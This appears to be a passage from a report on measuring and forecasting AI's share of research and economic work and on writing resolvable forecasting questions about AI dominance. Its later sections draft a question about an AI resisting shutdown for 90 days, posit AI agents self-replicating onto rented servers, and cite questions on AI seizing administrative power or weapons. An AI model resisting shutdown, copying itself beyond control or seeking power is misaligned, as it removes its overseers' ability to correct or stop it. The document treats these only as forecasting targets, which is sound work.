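Anthropic has a large supply of AI labour and a strong reason to use it, so its research is a good place to see whether capacity becomes work done. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure was for August, up from below 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude carries out the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges such work would affect the total.

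If AI takes over a fraction *s* of the work and people spend all their time on the rest, the same staff finish everything 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. At 26%, that is 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 50% share.

That fits with Anthropic's statement in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's more recent estimate is higher. From August to October, METR examined unreleased models, training data and computing records at Anthropic, and interviewed staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

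Much of this rests on benchmark scores. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. About a month earlier, Anthropic's documents gave lower figures of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

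METR estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, though it was very unsure of that number. If 80% of the 1.9-fold speedup came from AI, then using AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is more than the 1.35 implied by the work Claude leads, which makes sense because AI also helps with the work that people lead. Staff told METR that most progress still came from AI assisting people, but that there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

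Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. By the formula above, a 12-fold gain would mean that AI was doing 92% of the work. Even if the staff were right about their own tasks, most of the gain didn't carry through to better models, just as most of the gain in writing code didn't carry through to releases.

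METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

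Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If she is right, AI sped up research enough to meet that threshold while people still led about three-quarters of the research, by Anthropic's August figure.

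### Dividing the work among millions of copies

Human review and repair might stop mattering if AI could do every step of research, but Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that a large number of AI researchers would still add less than their number suggests. Doubling a factory's machines, workers and land can at least double its output, but if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of a design is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if somebody can split the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

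Trammell (2026), *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses the term "parallelization technology" for the means of using researchers at the same time. Examples include software that coordinates teams of agents, and a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to a factory at once. In his model, whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, sets the rate of research.

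Suppose a field has 10 million human researchers and gains AI workers equal to another 90 million. AI's capability share is then 90%. If the available tools can keep only 30 million of these 100 million researchers usefully busy, effective research effort rises threefold instead of tenfold.

Trammell gives two reasons for this ceiling. First, some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and adding chips lets developers run more experiments at once without shortening any of them. Second, research plans have to differ, and someone or something has to pass on each experiment's results. If every copy of a model has the same blind spots, a hundred copies may miss the same idea. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

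AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. After that, progress depends on how fast the ceiling keeps rising. If it rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, it never limits progress. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it rises only as fast as technology in general, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

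Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same period, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other. The experiment would show how far *N* × *q*, used to set a dominance threshold, overstates AI's contribution to research.

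Researchers also need chips for experiments, so the same formula can describe how AI labour and computing power combine. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, if *r* is −0.2, or σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and computing power have equal weights, the limit is 2⁵, or 32.

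The limit is very sensitive to *r*. It would be about 1,000-fold at *r* = −0.1 but only fourfold at *r* = −0.5. Any argument about whether a lack of chips will hold back AI researchers therefore needs a precise estimate of *r*.

### Counting tasks instead of workers

Some forecasters ask what fraction of tasks AI can do instead of counting workers. Tom Davidson used this approach to define the speed of AI's "takeoff", its progress to human level and beyond. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, takeoff begins when AI can automate 20% of economic tasks and ends when it can automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their share of economic output in 2022.

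Davidson's median estimate was that training AI able to do every task would take about 3,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them. With effective compute growing about 20-fold a year, crossing that gap would take about three years. His aggressive assumptions gave six months and his conservative ones 16 years.

He answered the objection that 20% is an arbitrary starting point with a measure that doesn't need one, the doubling time of world output. In his median case, ten years before AI can readily do all tasks, world output is doubling every 21 years, and two years before, it is doubling every 2.4 years.

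A task share has the advantage of needing no conversion rate between chips and workers. But it measures ability more than supply, because AI that can do a task in a test counts in full even if there are only enough chips to run a few copies.

The fixed 2022 weights also affect the result. Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks by those weights and does ten times as much of each, while people do the same amount of the other 10% as before. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two groups of tasks is 0.5, AI's share of the value of current output would be 47%, because its tasks have become cheap. AI would pass a 50% cut-off under the 2022 weights but not under current values.

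Some physical tasks could remain beyond AI's reach for a long time. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. AI can do all the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92, and in between people earn about half of all income. Bara assumes that computing grows 22% a year. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, these stages would take about 2.4 and 19 years.

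His inputs are rough, and the gap may already be narrowing. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built for that task, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave even odds that AI would make up 90% of the "quality adjusted" useful workforce in AI research by January 2030. He described this as being as good as having the human employees run ten times faster. A commenter replied that a share of the workforce and a tenfold speed-up didn't seem equivalent and suggested keeping only the speed-up. Greenblatt agreed that the speed-up was what he had meant.

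A workforce that is 90% AI has ten times as much labour as its people alone would supply. This gives a tenfold speed-up only if AI labour perfectly substitutes for human labour and adding workers speeds up work as much as making each worker faster.

One engineer working ten times faster often isn't equivalent to ten engineers. The faster engineer can finish ten steps that depend on each other in a tenth of the time, but adding nine colleagues doesn't achieve this because each step has to wait for the one before. The gap between counted capacity and work done can be large. Demirer and colleagues found that AI coding tools account for 94% of the lines of code their users produce, but those users release only 30% more software.

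Greenblatt also planned to judge the outcome by what credible people inside AI companies said. By that test, Anthropic may have reached a tenfold speed-up in October 2026, when staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity. METR estimated that the company's actual pace was about a sixth of that. A definition based on how productive people feel could give a date years earlier than one based on results.

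### Work that no number of people could do

The corrections so far all reduce AI's total. Defenders of human-equivalents could answer that the count may also be too low, because AI does some work that no group of people would finish in any reasonable time. Such work can't be converted, because there is no number of human hours to put in. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate for AlphaFold is a milder case, in which the number exists but is absurd.

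Developers already claim results of this kind. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Both statements come from companies selling the models. The two physics problems may have stayed open partly because few people were trying to solve them, so the result doesn't show that physicists couldn't have.

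Trammell gives two reasons to expect more of this. Each copy of an AI can keep getting more intelligent, much faster than people can, and developers may eventually make their models more varied in how they think than any human team. Greenblatt adds that by the time AI can cheaply replace top experts, a small amount of AI labour well beyond those experts' ability may be available at a higher price, because models can use more computing on one problem. That labour would count as only a few workers in a head count.

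The undercount matters most if the new ability applies to the step that is holding up the work. In the software chain, a model that wrote perfect code would increase the number of releases only slightly if people still reviewed the code as slowly as before, but a model that reviewers could trust without checking would increase it a lot.

Current models seem strongest where supply is already plentiful. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence. He considers it good at most computer-based intellectual work but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

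Narayanan hopes that people and AI together will do what neither could do alone, which he calls "co-superintelligence". If that happens, AI's share will depend on how the credit is divided. The joint result would disappear without either one, so either could be credited with all of it.

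## How to write a forecasting question about AI dominance

Even after forecasters choose what to count, the wording of the question alone can shift forecasts by years. The evidence for this comes from questions about related milestones, which thousands of people have answered.

### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and it publishes the median answer. Two of its popular questions ask when someone will announce a "general" AI system. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets the lower standard, and a companion question about the "first general AI system" sets a higher one. Both require a single system to pass every test, including a Turing test, in which judges hold conversations and try to tell the program from a person.

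| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | a typical college-educated person could easily pass every test | at least some people could pass every test |
| Conversation | a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for written conversation | a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
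| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a set of sentence puzzles, and a maths SAT score better than 75% of students | an average of 90% on MMLU with no subject below 75%, and 90% on a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Acting | exploring every room of an old Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | assembling a complicated model car from written instructions |
| Median in February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
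| Median in October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Median in July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

In the latest of these readings, the date for the higher bar is about four years after the date for the lower one. The weakly general date also moved ten months later while models were improving quickly. One likely reason is that nobody has much incentive to run an Atari test on a system already used to write software professionally, so the question can stay open after AI is able to meet its criteria.

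Forecasts on related questions can imply dates that seem out of order. In February 2025, Metaculus users expected the first superintelligent AI about 42 months after the first weakly general one. Added to their median date for weakly general AI, this gives April 2031, fifteen months before they expected the first "general" system. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and different people answered each question. The model car requirement may also explain part of the discrepancy, since a program could be far more intelligent than any person and still be unable to assemble the car.

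Questions with the same criteria can have different forecast dates on different sites. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question, and its expected date was 2036. Only 23 people had traded on it, and an expected date is an average, so a few very late guesses make it later. Changing a guess from 2080 to 2150 would hardly affect a median.

### Every task or every occupation

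The largest gap comes from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In 2023, the group asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

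An occupation is made of tasks, so machines should become able to do every occupation at about the same time as they become able to do every task. Both questions were about whether people could build the machines, not whether employers would buy them, so slow adoption can't explain the gap.

The survey's layout may have contributed. Before answering about all occupations, researchers gave dates for particular ones, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and picturing a surgeon may have made automation seem harder. A reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that respondents weren't thinking very carefully about the occupation question. If so, people who hold the same view of AI could give very different forecasts for a threshold worded by tasks and one worded by jobs.

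Forecasters can also move their own dates by changing a requirement. Three months after publishing its model, the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Part of the shift came from requiring AI to complete tasks that take humans one year instead of three. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total shift.

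### Cotra's milestones

In 2026 Ajeya Cotra argued in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that precise definitions matter more as AI gets closer. She wrote that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of somebody who expects powerful AI within a few years.

She started from her own definition of "full automation of AI R&D", the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She called the 25% arbitrary and asked what other values would mean. Farming would still lose 100% of its output without people, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. She distinguished three points between that complete dependence and machines that don't need people.

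| Milestone | What has to be true | Cotra's forecast for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | without people, machines would still make some progress, however slowly | within a couple of years, and possibly already reached |
| Parity | removing AI would slow progress more than removing people would | a couple of years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | removing people would speed progress up | within a year after parity |

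If "a couple" means two, adequacy is at most two years away, parity four and supremacy five. Choosing parity over adequacy doubles the wait, and choosing supremacy multiplies it by two and a half. These ratios are large because adequacy is so close. Under the delay formula, the gap in years between two definitions is the same however far away they are, so a three-year gap doubles a three-year forecast but adds only 6% to a fifty-year one.

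Parity in Cotra's sense doesn't mean a 50% share. People and machines make each other more productive, so the losses from removing each needn't add up to 100%. She writes that without modern machines, farm yields would probably fall by well over 90%, yet farming hasn't even reached adequacy.

Adequacy would also be hard to judge. Cotra thinks tens of thousands of today's agents might conceivably advance AI research over several years while producing a lot of bad code. Nobody will find out, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

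She applies the same milestones to AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants behind AI. Once AI research no longer needs people, she expects AI to learn the physical skills for production quickly, so the remaining work would mostly be building enough robots. Adequacy in production is close to the "self-sufficient" AI population she described in Planned Obsolescence in January, which could keep running and copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

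Her wording didn't make forecasters agree. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed self-sufficient AI with her and gave a median of 50 years until it arrives, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20. But the definition served its purpose, because the two were plainly disagreeing about the world and not about what a phrase meant.

### Forecasting inputs, then outcomes

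A forecaster can break a question about AI dominance into parts, such as the price of chips, and forecast each one. An experiment with Cotra's earlier work shows what can go wrong when those forecasts are combined.

In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI with the methods of the time. She then forecast when somebody could afford that much. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. Some questions closely matched Cotra's inputs, so Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

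| | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Years for spending on the largest training run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Model's chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
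| Date of transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

Spending on training made the biggest difference to the date. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a 35% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2070. Their own opinions were even further from hers. When the institute asked them directly about transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output rising 15% above its previous peak in a single year, their median was 3.75%.

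The 35% and the 3.75% don't strictly conflict. Cotra's model estimates whether developers could afford the computing, and the superforecasters probably doubted that the amount of computing she estimated would be enough, or that the economy would respond so fast. The two numbers imply about a one-in-nine chance that affordable computing would lead to such growth. The superforecasters and Cotra disagreed most about that chance, and the tournament had no question about it.

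Some of the answers conflict. The median superforecaster gave a 3% chance of 15% growth before 2100, which is lower than the 3.75% for the shorter period to 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of "AGI" by 2070 was 13%. The institute defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

People can check forecasts about inputs long before a question about 2070 resolves. By 2023 the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, but still less than a tenth of the $1 billion Cotra forecast for 2025.

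### What makes a question resolvable

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the rules people later use to decide its answer. They should name a source, a date, a rule for missing data and a judge. Each of these can fail for a question about AI dominance.

A source may revise its numbers. In March 2026, METR corrected its measure of how long a task AI can complete, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A forecaster who bet that a model would reach a level just below its old figure would have won in February and lost in April. Epoch AI also adjusts past chip counts when it learns more about prices. Resolution criteria can account for revisions by naming the edition of the data to use.

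A source may also stop being useful. The Loebner contest has ended, and the last thorough count of the world's general-purpose computers covers 2007. METR still publishes, but Wiblin (2026) notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models have reached the top of its scale because it has too few hard tasks. A question about whether AI will handle a month-long task could not then be resolved, however good AI became.

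A source can be accurate but not measure what the question asks about. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI on realistic tasks from many occupations, written with the help of hundreds of professionals. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 matched the human experts soon after the benchmark came out, while AI's effect on the economy stayed small. A question that used GDPval to decide when AI could do people's jobs would have resolved "yes" too early.

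A forecasting question needs one date by which the event must happen and a later date by which evidence of it must appear. Estimates of December chip sales come out months later, and a laboratory may keep a system secret for a while. Without the second date, a judge could resolve the question as "no" just before the evidence came out.

A rule for missing data matters because counting missing data as "no" by default favours forecasters who predicted "no". If developers stop publishing how much they use their models, that isn't evidence that AI is doing less work.

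Judges decide how a question's wording applies to cases nobody foresaw. For the general AI question, Metaculus accepts a demonstration or a credible statement by the developer. If people disagree, three people vote, according to Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier title of the same question. Accepting the developer's word is risky for a dominance question, because a developer that is about to sell shares may exaggerate.

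*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, proposes a "resolution council" to decide questions that no published source can settle. It describes the line between resolvable and unresolvable questions as fairly arbitrary. For example, it measures automated labour by how many fewer human hours it would later take to produce the same output as people did in 2023. By this measure, secretaries' work from 1960 might be 95% automated, since people now write their own emails. Finding that number could take a small research project, which somebody would have to agree to do.

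Without a council, people start arguing over definitions as soon as they try to bet. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten tried to bet on a forecast that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. One would accept only if both sides first defined "knowledge work" and agreed to count jobs that didn't exist yet.

Precise criteria can also measure the wrong thing. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* let people bet on whether the general AI question would be settled by a system that the market's creator wouldn't call AGI. Traders put the chance at 76%, though there were only seven of them.

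### Three questions for the end of 2029

The drafts below all use the same panel of three judges, whom the forecasters choose before anyone makes a forecast. The panel decides by majority and publishes its reasons.

**Compute share.** On 31 December 2029, will the world's AI chips be able to perform more operations per second than all human brains combined?

1. AI's side is the number of H100-equivalents sold by that date, from Epoch AI's chip sales data, multiplied by 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.
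2. The human side is the United Nations' estimate of world population, multiplied by 10¹⁵ operations per second. That figure for the brain stays fixed, whatever researchers later discover.
3. The answer is "yes" if AI's side is larger. With 8.6 billion people, this takes about 4.3 billion H100-equivalents.
4. The judges use the figures available on 1 July 2030 and ignore later revisions.
5. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing, the judges extend its last total at the growth rate of its final four quarters. If that total is from before 2028, the question is void.

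This draft compares chips with brains because there is no recent count of ordinary computers, and it fixes the unit as peak 8-bit speed.

**Capability share.** In the last quarter of 2029, will AI be able to do more work than all the people who could do their jobs from home?

1. The comparison group is everyone whose occupation appears on a fixed list of jobs that people can do entirely from home. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* cites research that puts nearly 40% of US jobs in this category. The judges take the number of workers worldwide from the International Labour Organization and count 40 hours a week for each.
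2. By July 2029 the judges draw 200 tasks at random from these occupations, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of people's time. They pay experienced workers to do the tasks and record the hours.
3. In January 2030 the best model on sale at the end of 2029 attempts the same tasks. Other experienced workers grade all the results without knowing which came from AI. The judges record the chip time, and subtract the time that people spend checking the model's work.
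4. The result is the number of full-time workers that one H100-equivalent replaces when it runs all week. The judges multiply this by half of all H100-equivalents sold, leaving the other half for training and research.
5. The answer is "yes" if AI's total exceeds the comparison group, and if AI also does acceptable work on tasks that fill at least half of the group's hours.
6. If the judges can't run the test, the question is void. They may not substitute a benchmark.

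The list of occupations settles in advance what readers of Astral Codex Ten were arguing about. Because AI must handle half of the group's hours, a huge surplus of translation can't count as legal advice. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb at METR that, of the tasks AI completes 50% of the time on average, it completes about a third every time, a third sometimes and a third never. More attempts help only with the tasks that AI completes sometimes.

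**Control.** Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, will an AI system keep running at large scale for 90 days after people try to shut it down?

1. The system must choose its own actions without a person approving each one.
2. Its owner or a government must have tried to stop every copy.
3. On the 90th day it must still be running on at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 110 megawatts.
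4. The system doesn't count if any person or organisation is knowingly keeping it running.
5. The judges decide from evidence that becomes public by 1 July 2030. If there is none, the answer is "no".

The size requirement excludes ordinary computer viruses, which can survive for years on neglected machines without being dominant. Excluding systems that people protect keeps a fight between two governments from counting as a loss of control to AI. A "yes" would mean people had lost control of one large system, which is less than AI dominance by any of the definitions based on control.

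The bar is lower because of the last rule. If AI took control completely, or hid well enough that nobody tried to stop it, the question would resolve "no" or no judges would be left to resolve it. Someone who correctly forecast a takeover would never get credit for it, so a control question has to be about events that happen before a takeover.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes two questions about such events. The first is about AI taking over administrative power by 2030. It resolves "yes" if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The second resolves "yes" if an AI that cost more than $5 million begins to seek power, such as by hacking or seizing weapons, and developers have to try to disable it. An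 attempt that succeeds at once would count, so this question would give an earlier warning than the 90-day question.

### One world, three answers

Suppose that by the end of 2029 companies have sold 900 million H100-equivalents, about what growth of 2.6-fold a year from mid-2026 would give. In the judges' test, each one replaces five full-time workers, and AI does acceptable work on tasks that fill 60% of the comparison group's hours. About 700 million people hold jobs they could do from home. In March 2029 a group of AI agents copied itself onto rented servers with 150,000 H100-equivalents, and its developer took 40 days to stop the last copy.

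| Question | Result | Answer | One change to the wording | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share | 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations per second for chips, 8.6 × 10²⁴ for brains; AI has 17% | no | 10¹⁴ operations per second for each brain, Moravec's figure; AI has 68% | yes |
| Capability share | 2.25 billion AI workers, 700 million people; AI has 76% | yes | all 3.6 billion paid workers; AI has 38% | no |
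| Control | stopped after 40 days | no | 30 days instead of 90 | yes |

A journalist in this world could truthfully report that AI had become dominant or that it hadn't. All three answers also reverse after one reasonable change to the question.

The two definitions also give dates nearly three years apart. If each chip had always replaced five workers, AI would have passed the capability threshold in the autumn of 2028 and would pass the compute threshold in the summer of 2031.

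Some of the changes would be easier to settle than others. No event in 2029 could show whether a brain is worth 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the compute answer depends on a number that forecasters picked beforehand. The choice of comparison group depends on what people care about. In the control question, the 40 days are a fact about what happened, so someone who thinks the limit should have been 30 days can still use that figure.

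### The end of 2028 as a question

Altman's claim about intellectual capacity in data centres needs similar treatment. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how to do this. It restates a prediction by Anthropic precisely enough to be proved true or false, and puts the chance of the restated version at about 6%. Its author gives the company some credit for predicting anything at all, but wishes it had also made predictions about the period before powerful AI.

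Judges could settle this version of Altman's claim: "On 31 December 2028, will the AI chips in data centres be able to do more hours of work per week, at the standard of an experienced worker, than the total hours the world's people are awake?" As in the earlier test of the claim, every chip counts as running day and night, and AI on phones counts as zero. In early 2029, the judges measure the conversion rate with the same kind of test as in the capability question, using models that were on sale on 31 December 2028.

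This wording leaves one unknown, which is how much human work an H100-equivalent can do. If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be about 340 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. The world's 8.5 billion people will be awake for about 950 billion hours a week, so each H100-equivalent would have to do about 2,800 hours of human work a week, as much as 70 full-time employees. Epoch AI's 2025 figures from METR's software tasks imply 7 to 70 employees per H100-equivalent when adjusted to a 40-hour week. For the claim to be true, the top of that range would have to hold for everything people think about. The number could be higher with better models or lower on longer tasks.

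The rewritten question drops Altman's condition about early superintelligence. Keeping it would make the question conditional, and void unless superintelligence has arrived by then. That would require a test for superintelligence, which is harder to write than the question itself, and if the condition failed, no forecasts would be scored.

A check one year earlier would be more useful. If AI's capacity grows tenfold in 2028, it has to equal a tenth of humanity's at the end of 2027, or 9% of the combined total, to reach half by the end of 2028. If the judges measured a share of 1% in December 2027, AI's capacity would have to grow about a hundredfold in the remaining year.

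### One headline question or several indicators

A single question about dominance is easy to report and keeps people from choosing whichever indicator suits them. But it may not resolve for years, and by then it is too late to act on the answer. McCaslin and colleagues tested whether forecasters learn more from narrower questions.

They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which events with at least a 10% chance of happening would change that probability a lot. They wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecast of extinction if it did or didn't happen.

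McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", which depends on how much a forecaster would revise their forecast and how likely that revision is. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise this to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. The forecaster should expect their forecast to move by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. An event that would raise the forecast to 80% but has only a 1% chance of happening gives an expected move of about 1.4 points. Asking about the second event is less informative because it will almost certainly not happen. The study's measure is more elaborate than this average but works on the same principle.

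McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored as more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few of these questions that the difference could have been due to chance.

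McCaslin and colleagues scored individual questions as a percentage of the highest possible value. A platform question about intelligence parity between humans and machines, the closest of those reported to a dominance threshold, scored 0.14%. The question about AI taking over administrative power scored 3.55%, about 25 times as much. One about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, scored 1.68%, and it has the advantage that anyone can look up a company's revenue.

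This is weaker evidence against headline questions than it seems. The score measures how informative a question is about extinction, so somebody who cares about jobs or political power would get different scores. The eight superforecasters were also fairly sceptical about the risk from AI. Both they and the experts found concrete harms informative, but the experts put more weight on questions about advanced abilities and whether developers had made AI safe, and might have rated parity higher. The popular questions also weren't written as early warnings, so doing better than them in that role is a modest achievement.

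Indicators also have to be linked to the outcome they are meant to help predict. The superforecasters in the tournament forecast chip prices and training costs, but nobody could deduce from those answers what they thought about transformative AI. The tournament could have supplied the link by asking how likely transformative AI would be if the compute became affordable. Indicators of dominance need the same kind of link. For example, forecasters could answer the 90-day control question twice, first assuming that AI passes the capability threshold and then assuming that it doesn't. Equal answers would mean that the forecaster sees no connection between AI's share of work and people's ability to stop it.

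A workable set of questions could be small. Each year from 2027, judges could measure three inputs to the capability question: the stock of chips, the number of workers each chip replaces, and the fraction of working hours that AI can handle. Failed or slow shutdowns and the administrative question cover control. McCaslin and colleagues describe their process as very labour-intensive and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. The task test would probably cost more than all the interviews, since it requires paying professionals to do 200 jobs solely for the test.
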